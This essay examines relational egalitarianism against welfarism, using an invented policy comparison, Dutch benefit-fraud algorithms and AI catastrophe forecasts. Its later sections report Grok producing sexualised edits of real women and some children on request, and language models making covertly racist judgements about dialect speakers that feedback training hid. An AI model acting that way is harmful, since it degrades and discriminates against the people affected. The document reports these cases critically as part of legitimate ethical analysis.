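# Relational Equality and the Comparison of AI Harms with AI Catastrophe

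## What is being compared, and by what measure?

Relational egalitarianism is the view in political philosophy that justice requires people to relate to one another as equals, and not only to have fair shares of money, opportunity or other goods. On this view, a state that treats some citizens as inferiors, or as presumed cheats, wrongs them even if their incomes and health are unchanged. The view has new applications now that governments and firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applicants, patients and claimants. There is also some chance that AI will kill a large fraction of humanity. Work on both problems draws on the same limited money and political attention, and anyone who allocates these by adding up expected losses of welfare will tend to favour work on the catastrophe.

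Few authors have asked directly what a relational egalitarian should make of that result. Most of the relevant arguments come from work on equality, risk and value written about other cases, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

### Welfarism and expected welfare

Welfarism is the view that outcomes should be ranked only by how well off the individuals in them are. The economist Amartya Sen gave a standard formulation of it in *Equality of What?* (1979), where the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it. "Utility" is the economists' word for how well off a person is. If every person is exactly as well off in one outcome as in another, a welfarist must therefore rank the two equally, even if they differ in who has power over whom or in what officials have written in people's files.

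Utilitarians are welfarists who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's utility, but a welfarist could instead judge it by the welfare of the worst-off person. Sen showed why someone might want to, with the case of a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between them gives more to the pleasure-wizard, who gets more utility from the money, so the disabled man ends up with less income as well as less utility from each amount. A welfarist who gives extra weight to the badly off can avoid this. The relational complaint against welfarism is that welfarists can value respect, liberty or freedom from another's power only for what these add to somebody's welfare, and it applies even to welfarists who care very much about inequality.

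Welfarism ranks outcomes, and a policy rarely leads to one outcome for certain. The usual way to handle this is to take the welfare in each possible outcome, multiply it by that outcome's probability, and add up the results:

EW(a) = p₁W₁ + p₂W₂ + … + pₙWₙ

Here *a* is the policy, p₁ is the probability of the first possible outcome if the government adopts *a*, W₁ is the total welfare of everyone in that outcome, and so on for all *n* outcomes. By this formula, a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100 deaths is as bad as one certain death, if the lives are otherwise alike. The formula sums welfare across people and weights each outcome in proportion to its probability, but a welfarist could reject either of these steps.

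### Equality as a relation between people

In the decades after John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971, philosophers of equality argued mostly about whether a just society should distribute welfare, resources or opportunities, and how evenly. The political theorist Iris Marion Young found this debate too narrow. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), she objected that theorists who equate justice with distribution concentrate on income, goods and jobs, and overlook the institutions that produce the distribution. She also argued that when they extend the idea to power or self-respect, they describe something that exists only between people as if it were a possession.

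Young's examples are more persuasive than the abstract statement. When a major employer announces that it will close its plant in an Ohio city, residents snicker at talk of compensation, because their complaint is that a private firm could decide to wreck the local economy without consulting them. Clerical workers object to typing meaningless numbers all day at monitored speeds, and Young thought they would object just as much if they earned $30,000 a year. Young still thought distribution mattered, and wrote that getting basic goods to people in severe deprivation "must be a first priority". That priority is relevant when the rival claim is about survival.

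This kind of injustice also doesn't require anyone to intend harm. In the chapter *Five Faces of Oppression* (reprinted in 2014), Young found much of it in the ordinary practices of a well-intentioned liberal society, carried on by people mostly just doing their jobs. The chapter predates modern AI, but the description fits an automated system that no official designed to demean anyone.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticized luck egalitarianism, the view that the point of equality is to compensate people for undeserved bad luck, such as poor natural talents or an accident. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson argued that egalitarian political movements had always had a different aim, to end oppression and create a community whose members stand in relations of equality. A scheme that compensates people for inferior talents may get the amounts right and still insult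 them. Anderson compared it to the Poor Laws, under which the destitute could claim help from the state only by accepting an inferior status. Samuel Scheffler also criticized luck egalitarianism in *What Is Egalitarianism?* (2003). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), Scheffler's later work belongs to a strand that models a society of equals on relationships such as friendship or marriage. In a good marriage, neither partner dominates the other, and both also have an equal say in how things go and interests that carry equal weight.

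Relational egalitarians differ over how much of this justice demands. Some care most about equality of power, others about whether people look down on one another, and they disagree about whether private snubs are a matter of justice at all. The Stanford entry notes that they are often clearer about what they oppose than about the society they want. Three of their terms will do most of the work in the comparison with catastrophe:

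- Domination is being subject to another's power to interfere when nothing suitably checks that power, whether or not the other ever uses it. In Anderson's phrase, people who are dominated live "at the mercy of others' wills".
- Stigmatisation is marking a person or group as of lower worth, or as suspect, because of who they are.
- Equal standing is the status of someone whose claims, word and interests count as much as anyone else's. Anderson gave it a practical test: others recognise a duty to listen and respond to such a person, who never has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing.

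A relational wrong consists in how a person is placed or treated in relation to others, whatever the effect on their welfare. Anderson wrote that nothing can justify dominating, demeaning or exploiting people, "except just punishment for crimes and defense against violence". Read literally, that forbids trading such treatment for any gain elsewhere. But Anderson was arguing against social hierarchy and not writing about catastrophic risk, so it would be rash to infer from the sentence how governments should rank their spending.

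### Harms and wrongs

People often use "AI harms" to mean two different things at once. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) observes that most articles on algorithmic harm never define "harm", and it borrows the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harms and wrongs. A harm is a setback to a person's interests, and a person has an interest in anything whose condition leaves them better or worse off. A wrong is unjust treatment, which violates what others owe the person.

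Harming and wronging can each occur without the other. A man who injures an unprovoked attacker in self-defence harms the attacker but does not wrong him. An automated system that justifiably selects an employee for redundancy may also harm the employee badly without wronging them. Diberardino and colleagues adapted a hiring example to show the reverse. A company's algorithm rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group. She already disliked the company, would have turned down its offer, and happily accepts one from another company. The first company has wronged her but has not necessarily harmed her.

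Feinberg wrote that few wrongs are not to some extent harms, which is a reason for caution about any example of a large wrong that does no harm. His idea of harm also covers more than a loss of measured welfare, because he counted a degree of freedom from coercion among human interests. It seems, then, that a person under someone else's unchecked power could be harmed in Feinberg's sense even if every official index of their income, health and satisfaction held steady. A government's measures of welfare could therefore miss some harms as well as the wrongs that are not harms.

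### AI catastrophe and its probability

An AI catastrophe is an event, caused or enabled by AI, that kills a very large number of people, up to human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad routes that worry experts: people could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to make biological agents, or they could lose control of the AI.

Words like "doom" and "catastrophic" don't always refer to mass death. Axios found that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and to others the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of expert judgements, defines "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harms on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy. The experts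 gave 18 of 24 risks more than a one-in-ten chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if organisations took no further measures against them. That figure is hard to use here because the definition is so broad. Domination could meet it without any deaths, and relational wrongs would then count on both sides of the comparison.

Estimates are much lower when the question is narrower. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, those forecasts rise to 1%,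 5% and 10%.

Estimates of the chance of AI doom are considered opinions that nobody can check scientifically. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has put the chance at 10% to 20%. Axios reports that he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

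A median also does not show how the answers are distributed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when a 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. An expected-welfare calculation that gives every respondent equal weight has to use the mean, which here is more than three times the median.

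### Policy A and Policy B

The following case is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A government has money for one of two policies, which cost the same.

Policy A lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill 1 billion people by one in a million.

Policy B ends an automated system that labels 500,000 benefit claimants as suspected frauds and gives them no real way to appeal. The benefits agency eventually finds its mistakes and refunds the money, so the claimants' measured loss of welfare is near zero.

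The value of Policy A in expected deaths is the number of people who would die multiplied by the change in probability:

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths averted

If each of those people would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that comes to 40,000 life-years. Policy A averts 1,000 expected deaths whether the starting risk is 2% or 10%, so the experts' wide disagreement about that risk does not affect the result. The size of the reduction is harder to establish. The lowest of the institute's forecasts, 0.08%, is 800 chances in a million, and no survey could detect the effect of a policy that removed one of them. The example therefore assumes that the government knows the figure. It also assumes a death toll of 1 billion, a little over a tenth of the world's population, rather than extinction, which would bring the value of all future generations into the calculation.

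Policy B saves no lives. Suppose, generously, that "near zero" means each claimant loses the equivalent of one day of healthy life. Across 500,000 people that is about 1,370 life-years, so the expected welfare gain from Policy A is still nearly thirty times as large as the gain from Policy B. If the loss were exactly zero, a welfarist would have to call the worlds with and without the system equally good, and so see no value in Policy B.

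A relational egalitarian will instead say that Policy B stigmatises half a million people by marking them as probable cheats because they claim benefits. The agency also dominates them, since they cannot check its power and get a refund only when it decides that it has made a mistake. It gives no weight to their own word that they are honest, so they lack equal standing. Anderson held that "private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression", and a refund is a private satisfaction. But Anderson offered that line as a condition any theory of equality should meet, and a welfarist who does not already accept it will want an argument that people can be wronged when they are no worse off.

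A government often need not choose between reducing AI harms and preventing AI catastrophe. In the institute's survey, the median expert thought rapid AI progress would make a mass-death catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely as slow progress would. The median forecast also put the chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 at roughly 25% if progress was rapid. When experts were not asked to assume any particular pace of AI progress, the number of authoritarian states they expected hardly changed. If those forecasts are right, a measure that slowed AI down, or gave institutions longer to adapt, might serve both aims. A government has to choose when a single budget, a small team of regulators or a crowded legislative session has room for only one of them.

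## How can people be wronged if they are no worse off?

A welfarist sees no value in Policy B if the benefit claimants lose no welfare. A relational egalitarian can reply as follows:

1. Two outcomes can be exactly alike in how well off each person is and still differ in who stands above whom.
2. In at least some such pairs, that difference matters morally.
3. Welfarism ranks two outcomes as equally good whenever each person is as well off in one as in the other.
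4. So welfarism leaves out something that matters morally.

Premise 3 only restates the definition, so a critic has to reject premise 1 or premise 2. Premise 2 leaves open how the difference matters. The outcome with the hierarchy may be worse, or some people in it may have failed to give others what they owe them. *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* (2023) distinguishes these two views from a third, that equal relations are good because they make people's lives go better. It argues that the strongest reason for the ideal is that people owe it to one another to live as equals. Someone who accepted only this reason could agree with the welfarist about which outcomes are better and still deny that governments should choose policies by expected welfare.

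This kind of argument depends on examples. Sen called it a "case-implication critique", which tests a principle by its results in a stark case. A "prior-principle critique" instead tests the principle against a more fundamental one.

### Three cases

Sen's own counterexample comes from *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements*, another of his papers from 1979. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, describes it. In outcome x, person 1 is poorer than person 2. In y, an egalitarian government has moved some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In z, the government lets person 1 torture person 2, which person 1 enjoys. The numbers here are only illustrative:

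| Outcome | Welfare of person 1 | Welfare of person 2 | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 | 100 | Nothing changes hands |
| y | 70 | 80 | Redistribution |
| z | 70 | 80 | Torture |

If the redistribution is an improvement on x, a welfarist has to say that the torture is an equally large improvement. Sen concluded that welfarism is "a very limiting approach" because it ignores where people's utility comes from.

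The utilitarian R. M. Hare called examples of this kind "fantastic". He argued that no real sadist enjoys cruelty enough to outweigh the victim's suffering, and that ordinary moral principles were not designed for a world where one did. Chang answers that the enjoyment need not be intense, because a critic can add more people who enjoy the persecution and reduce the number of victims until the total favours it. That works against a utilitarian, who adds up welfare, but it doesn't make Sen's own numbers easier to believe. Torture usually ruins people for years, and a law that allowed it would frighten everyone else, so it is hard to keep in mind that person 2 is as well off in z as in y. Torture is also an attack on the body, so anyone who believes in rights over one's own body can explain what is wrong with z without mentioning standing. The case is therefore better evidence that welfare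 numbers leave something out than that they leave out standing.

The case of the kindly master is more relevant. In the version in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), a benevolent master lets her slave do as he wants, but only with her permission. We can compare him with a free man who has the same work, meals, friends and contentment. A welfarist will point out that the master might change her mind, which lowers the slave's expected welfare. But we can suppose that the chance of this is tiny, and that the free man runs the same chance of some equally bad accident. We can also suppose that the slave neither worries about her moods nor makes any effort to please her. The two men's prospects are now equal, yet the slave still seems to have a complaint that the free man lacks.

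Another case would be an 85-year-old woman in a care home whose staff choose her clothes, answer the doctor's questions for her and talk to her as if she were four. She is able to decide these things herself, but the staff choose well, and she takes their behaviour for kindness and is as content as she would be if they asked her. In *Unjust Equal Relations*, Bengtson says that relating to someone as a moral equal means giving equal importance to both their interests and their agency. The staff give equal importance to her interests but not to her agency. If they wrong her, then someone can suffer a relational wrong without being unhappy or aware of it. This is the least secure of the three cases, though, because many people would say that running her own life is part of her life going well, in which case she is worse off.

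### Pettit and Kolodny on what the complaint is

The philosopher Philip Pettit, a leading defender of republicanism, thinks the slave's complaint is that he is unfree. Republicanism is a tradition going back to ancient Rome that understands freedom as the opposite of slavery. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts with single choices. Someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Anyone with the power to interfere more or less at will dominates the choice. An employer who could sack a worker for speaking about the government dominates her choice whether to speak even if he lets her, so she is not free in making it.

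Pettit thinks such power becomes clearly objectionable when it covers a person's basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society. His examples include moving house, making contracts and getting access to material resources. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A timid person with good legal protection passes this "eyeball test", and a defiant slave fails it. The power can be objectionable even if only its holder knows about it. A person who learns only afterwards that someone had such power over her will recognise that she was badly placed all along. If this is right, examples for premise 1 are easy to find, since an unused power may never affect anyone's welfare.

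Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, argues in *The Pecking Order* (2023) that the complaint is about rank. He writes in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* that people have claims that they "not be set beneath another natural person in a social hierarchy". (A natural person is an individual human being, not a company or state.) He reaches this view by elimination. Most people believe that officials should treat like cases alike and that discrimination is wrong. Kolodny argues that neither belief can rest entirely on people's interest in having the means to a fulfilling life, or on their rights against trespass on their person, property or choices. He conjectures that a claim against inferiority explains the rest.

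On this view, one person can be another's inferior by being under their power, by having less power over third parties, or by getting less regard for no good reason. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) gives an example that involves no difference in power. The law announces more severe and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than for assaults on black people, but both deter equally well. Black citizens are therefore no less safe, but they still have an objection to the law. This may be the best equal-welfare case, if one sets aside the distress of knowing about the law. It also resembles Policy B, where part of the complaint is about what the label implies about people who claim benefits.

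Kolodny thinks worries about domination combine two concerns, one about invasion and one about hierarchy. He also objects, as Simpson had before him, that republicans find domination everywhere. Simpson imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of whom can interfere with him without another's help. Simpson argues that they still dominate him, because he does as he likes only with their joint permission. His more realistic case is a Dalit man (a member of the castes once called "untouchable") who draws water from a village well that upper castes also use. The villagers have all sincerely given up caste, and he no longer thinks about being attacked. But only their convictions protect him, and for Pettit another person's goodwill is never enough to make someone free. Since any group of neighbours could gang up on anybody, Simpson concludes that republican freedom is impossible. A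 government could then hardly use domination to decide which systems to end, because everyone would be dominated all the time.

Pettit replies by distinguishing an existing agent's power to interfere with a person from the mere possibility that such an agent will come to exist. The kindly master already has this power. Villagers who have never thought of acting together do not form an agent, and people who do not know that others would back them lack the power to interfere. But a café full of hostile racists dominates a black customer who walks in if each of them knows that the rest would join in. On Pettit's view, people should worry about a gang that might form only to the extent that it is likely to form, whereas the master's power is objectionable however unlikely she is to use it.

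Pettit also criticizes Kolodny's view. On his reading of it, people are subordinated only if they register the other party's superior power, so a change of attitude can end the subordination without any change in the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. On Kolodny's account, as Pettit reads it, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald felt only goodwill toward her and perhaps even regretted his power. Nora could also end her subordination by defying him, and Pettit thinks it follows that people in her position may be to blame if they don't.

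This criticism depends partly on Pettit's reading. Pettit reports that superior power can become subordination when the stronger party exercises it, when the stronger party endorses it, or when the weaker party submits to it. Pettit himself adds, with a "presumably", that the weaker party has to notice the exercise of power. If the weaker party need not notice, the care home staff subordinate the old woman just by running her life. The example of Torvald is harder to answer, but Kolodny could perhaps say that a law which puts husbands over wives also shows wives less regard, whatever Torvald feels.

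Pettit is willing to treat domination and subordination as separate complaints, each with its own force. Slavery and caste inspired both accounts, but they are wrong for so many reasons that they can't settle which account is better. The equal-welfare argument doesn't depend on the answer, since either complaint would make premise 2 true. Other cases do separate the accounts. Kolodny's explains the unequal punishments, which Pettit's can't. But Kolodny thinks that individuals can rank below officials and not below a collective body, so only Pettit's account allows an organisation as such to be the offender. Kolodny's view therefore makes it harder to say who stands above a claimant when software decides.

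### Hellman and Moreau on discrimination

The legal philosophers Deborah Hellman and Sophia Moreau have asked what makes discrimination wrong, and their answers help with cases like Policy B, where the problem is partly a label. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Hellman argues that drawing distinctions between people is wrong when it demeans some of them. To demean people is to treat them as having lower moral worth, from a position of enough power or status to put them down. Whether an act is demeaning depends on what it means in a society with that history, not on what the agent intended or how the victim feels. In a country with a history of segregation, a headteacher who seats pupils by race demeans some of them even if every child gets an equally good chair, whereas one who seats them by surname does not.

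Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) counts unfair subordination among several wrongs in discrimination. A practice subordinates a social group when it helps keep the group's members below others in power and authority, with less consideration or more censure, while stereotypes make their position look natural or deserved. Hellman would ask what calling someone a probable fraud expresses, given how officials have treated poor people. Moreau would also ask whether such labels help keep claimants, as a group, in a position where nobody believes them. Applying their accounts to claimants is an inference, and it needs historical and social facts that the example of Policy B leaves out.

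### Could the victims be worse off after all?

A welfarist could deny premise 1 and say that the slave and the old woman must be worse off in some way nobody has measured. How plausible this is depends on what welfare is. If it is happiness, the old woman loses nothing. Chang notes that economists generally define utility as the satisfaction of preferences. On that definition, a slave who would rather be free is worse off than the free man, but a slave who had learned not to want freedom would not be worse off. A third kind of theory lists the ingredients of a good life, and if autonomy and liberty are on the list, both the slave and the old woman are worse off however they feel.

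A welfarist can use such a list to answer any particular example. But to add standing to the list, they must first accept that it is bad to be another person's inferior, which is most of what the relational egalitarian wanted to establish. It is also less clear that the list can cover the unequal punishments. If a black citizen is worse off merely because the law condemns assaults on other people more strongly, then any complaint seems to count as a loss of welfare. Whether standing should count as part of welfare is partly a practical question about measurement. Even if it should, it doesn't follow that existing welfare figures include it.

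### Is a wrong that affects nobody's life mysterious?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng rejects premise 2, using a prior-principle argument in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990). Nothing matters morally in a world that never contains a conscious being, and Ng thinks the same is true of a world whose inhabitants are conscious but can never feel happy or miserable. If something in our world mattered without affecting anybody's feelings, directly or indirectly, it could also matter in that second world, since the two cases would not differ in any relevant way. But nothing matters there, so Ng concludes that things in our world can matter only through their effects on feelings.

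A relational egalitarian can accept everything Ng says about the unfeeling world and still reject the last step of the argument. Even if only creatures that can feel have claims on others, those claims need not all be about feelings. People in our world have a claim to equal standing that nobody in the unfeeling world would have, and this difference is relevant.

Ng also proposes an explanation for why people believe in wrongs of this kind. Rights generally promote welfare, so people come to value them for their own sake and feel disturbed when someone violates them. Ng suggests asking people why a right matters, then why that reason matters, until they have no further answer. If they say free speech matters because it deters dictatorship, for example, the next question is why dictatorship should be deterred. He predicts that most people will eventually appeal to welfare. This is a more serious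 difficulty for the relational egalitarian, because people might have learned to object to masters simply because most masters are cruel, and they would then object to the kindly one whether or not she wrongs anybody. That possibility is a reason to put less weight on their reaction, though it doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken.

Some relational egalitarians make this wrong hard to understand. Martin O'Neill has argued that equal relations are valuable in themselves, apart from any benefit to people's welfare. Bengtson illustrates this with an equal marriage in a sexist society, where neighbours punish the couple for ignoring the local norms. On this view, the marriage would have impersonal value even if an unequal one would have been better for both partners. Readers can fairly ask what that value is for. Kolodny avoids the question by holding that an objection to a social structure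 must ultimately be one that some individual can make on their own behalf. The qualified job applicant whom a company rejected because of her group has such an objection, even though she was happier elsewhere, and so do the claimants.

The legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have a more formal objection. As Chang reports, they claim that anyone who gives weight to something besides individual welfare must sometimes favour making everybody worse off. Applied to the equal-welfare argument, the reasoning runs like this. Suppose that outcome Y is better than outcome Z because nobody in Y is another's inferior, although each person has the same welfare in both. Let Z+ be the same as Z except that every person has a tiny amount, ε, of extra welfare. For each person i,

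Wᵢ(Y) = Wᵢ(Z) < Wᵢ(Z) + ε = Wᵢ(Z+)

If ε is small enough, it presumably doesn't cancel out whatever made Y better than Z, so Y is still better than Z+, even though everyone has more welfare in Z+.

Chang replies that a theory with several principles can give priority to the principle that an outcome is better if everybody prefers it. Fairness then decides only the cases where people's preferences conflict. A tiny welfare gain for each person could therefore suddenly reverse the ranking of Y and Z, which is awkward. But this happens only if everybody prefers the outcome with the gain. If the slave would rather be free than have the gain, preferences conflict and fairness still counts.

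Policy A gives nearly everyone a small benefit of this kind. Suppose that the catastrophe's 1 billion victims would be a random selection from about 8 billion people, and that each would lose 40 years of life. Cutting the chance of the catastrophe by one in a million then gives each person, including each claimant, about two and a half minutes of extra life expectancy. If the fraud label does not reduce the claimants' welfare, Policy A improves even their expected welfare by more than Policy B does. But they might well give up two and a half minutes to be rid of the label, in which case not everyone prefers Policy A.

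### Can equal relations be unjust?

Some criticism comes from within relational egalitarianism. Bengtson sets out two versions of the view, which Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has distinguished. On the outcome version, a situation can be just only if everyone relates as equals. On the luck version, it can be just only if anyone who is another's inferior is responsible for being so, which allows for hierarchies that people have brought on themselves.

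Bengtson goes further and argues that, on some versions of relational egalitarianism, relating as equals can itself be unjust. A two-year-old with as much power as a parent over meals, bedtime and the tablet would choose badly. If moral standing depends on the capacity for rational agency, and justice requires people with unequal moral standing to relate as unequals, then it would be unjust for parent and toddler to relate as equals. Bengtson thinks such views may also give a reason to grant some adults less political power than others, contrary to "one person, one vote".

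As Bengtson recognises, a relational egalitarian might answer that giving the toddler an equal say is wrong simply because it harms the toddler. Equality would still matter, but the child's interests would limit it. This reply is plausible, and an egalitarian who gives it concedes that welfare sometimes determines how equal a relationship should be.

Premise 2 is unaffected either way, since it requires only that some differences in standing matter when welfare is equal. The toddler example does rule out the simpler rule that the more equal of two outcomes is always the more just. Some people may properly make decisions for others who cannot yet make their own, or no longer can. The care home staff could appeal to this if the old woman had lost the ability to make her own decisions, but in the example she has not.

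## Which uses of AI dominate, stigmatise or deny equal standing?

The cases so far have mostly been thought experiments, designed so that nobody's welfare changes. Real AI systems that mistreat people usually also make them lose money, work or sleep, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint is about standing. It helps to imagine that somebody repairs the harm completely, by refunding the money, making up for the distress and correcting the record. Any complaint that remains may be relational, but it need not be. A thief who returns a bicycle along with a generous sum of money has still wronged its owner, and we can explain why without a theory of equality.

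### Domination: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and reclaims any excess later. From 2013 the tax authorities, who run the scheme, used a "risk classification model" to find applications likely to contain mistakes. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), the Dutch data protection authority's decision to fine the finance minister, describes the model. A self-learning algorithm scored each month's applications on dozens of indicators, such as how many children the applicant had. An employee then manually reviewed the 100 applications with the highest scores.

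From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted dual nationals as Dutch. Being a foreigner could raise an applicant's score in combination with other indicators. The regulator found that using this indicator discriminated without an objective justification. Nationality has some relevance to childcare benefit, because foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to qualify, but the tax authorities could have used an indicator for lawful residence itself. The fine of €2.75 million also covered two other uses of nationality data. In one, staff looking for organised fraud ran a search in 2014 that returned 6,074 benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The minister accepted the findings and said that this should never have happened.

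Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes what happened to the people the model selected. Their payments stopped at once. The employee who reviewed a case could not see which information had produced the score. Parents had to send more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit, but when they asked what was missing, they often got no answer. The authorities could reclaim everything over a missing signature, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. If an alleged fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authorities also recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and that person could no longer repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. A parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

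Amnesty International calls the model a small, though important, part of the affair, which people often cite as an example of what an algorithm can do. The regulator's figures support this assessment. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected 8,400 in seven years, a fifth of the number of people who came forward, so most of them must have come under suspicion in some other way. Staff could also discriminate without software. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found tax staff had instructions to use people's nationality and appearance to judge whether they were fraud risks.

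A welfarist can condemn all of this, because evictions and debts are losses of welfare. But even if the compensation (€30,000 or more for each of the first 19,000 recipients) had made up for every loss, the parents could still object that for years officials could take away their income without giving a reason, and that they had no effective way to make the officials give one. If Pettit is right that people can be dominated by power that is never used, parents who were never accused have this complaint too, since the authorities had the same power over them. Far more than 42,000 people would then have been dominated, although most of them would have a much weaker complaint than a family that lost its home.

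The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia kept using algorithms to look for benefit fraud after the scandal, and that these seem to flag certain groups disproportionately. In May 2026, a commission in the Netherlands urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times (2026).

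### Stigmatisation: prejudice against a dialect

Researchers who study bias in AI distinguish allocative from representational harm. Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, traces the distinction to Kate Crawford. A system does allocative harm when it withholds opportunities or resources from a group, for example by not showing its members housing advertisements. It does representational harm when it reinforces a group's subordination, for example by stereotyping or demeaning its members. Kong argues that an ideal of equal distribution explains what is wrong with allocative harm, but that we need the ideal of people relating as equals to explain what is wrong with representational harm.

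In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for prejudice against speakers of African American English. They gave the models short texts in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like. In one version of the test, the paired texts had the same meaning. The models tended to associate the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", though they described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them openly. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the text was the only evidence, they convicted these speakers about 69% of the time, against 62% for speakers of Standard American English. When choosing between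 life imprisonment and death for murder, they chose death about 28% of the time, against 23%. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models more acceptable, had reduced the open prejudice but not the hidden one.

These gaps were measured in models from 2019 to 2023, so they may differ in the models people use in 2026. The court trials were also hypothetical. If a court or employer did rely on such a model, the main complaint would be about extra convictions and lost jobs, which are allocative harms.

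Suppose an employer notices the bias and adjusts the scores so that speakers of both dialects get the same jobs. The model still associates one group's speech with stupidity, but this may not stigmatise anyone. In Anderson's account, as Kong reports it, a group is stigmatised through stereotypes that people publicly endorse, and a probability inside the model that nobody reads is hardly public. The hidden bias is therefore better evidence of a threat to people's jobs and liberty than of a relational wrong that has already happened.

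Kong gives examples of AI output that itself demeans people. Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean companies for stories about an unsolved murder that included a culprit, a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. This work was exploratory, and Kong gives no figures. In another case, image-tagging software labelled photographs of Black people "gorilla". Such a tag takes no money from anyone and a company can delete it quickly, but it repeats an old way of denying that Black people are fully human. Hellman argues that what an act expresses depends on a society's history, which explains why this tag is worse than tagging a bicycle as a horse. Of all these examples, the tag is the clearest case of stigmatisation, though it may have the least measurable harm.

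Some of Kong's other examples are less clear. Kong argues that stereotypes, such as a model drawing every chief executive as a man, can be wrong even when statistically accurate, because they help keep a hierarchy in place. But Kong also says that such pictures may discourage girls from pursuing the job, which would be a loss of opportunity that a welfarist can count.

A fraud label can do both kinds of harm. The Dutch tax office kept a blacklist of 270,000 possible fraudsters, and DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the regulator found six kinds of breach. WTOP adds that the office often got personal details wrong and so labelled people as fraudsters by mistake. This list is the nearest real counterpart to the 500,000 suspected claimants of Policy B. A refund might not be enough to put things right for the people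 on it. Naudts (2024) points out in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* that organisations can easily store, share and reuse a digital classification, and that even an inaccurate label may stay with a person.

### Equal standing: Grok's images of real people

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people, most of them women, to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. Grok often posted the results publicly, where the women and their acquaintances could see the images. Some showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

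The measurable harm is serious here too. It includes humiliation and fear, and possibly damage to a woman's work if colleagues see the picture. Suppose X deletes an image within seconds, before its subject or anyone she knows has seen it. She could still complain that a stranger had her undressed on request and that her refusal, had anyone asked, would have counted for nothing. But rights over one's own body and image explain much of that complaint, as they did in Sen's torture case. Equality adds something when a woman posts an opinion and someone replies with such a picture, because people then treat her as something to look at instead of listening to her. Still, most of what people found outrageous about the affair would be outrageous on almost any moral view, so it is weak evidence for relational egalitarianism in particular.

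Having a say is a plainer example of equal standing. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that the people an AI system affects should have a part in governing it, whether or not this leads to better decisions. As part of their case, they describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it fairer, but letting them discuss and change the division did, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. Perhaps people valued having a say, or perhaps, as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, trying out alternatives convinced them that the original division was already the best. The experiment also measured only what people thought was fair, so it can't show that ignoring people wrongs them when they don't mind.

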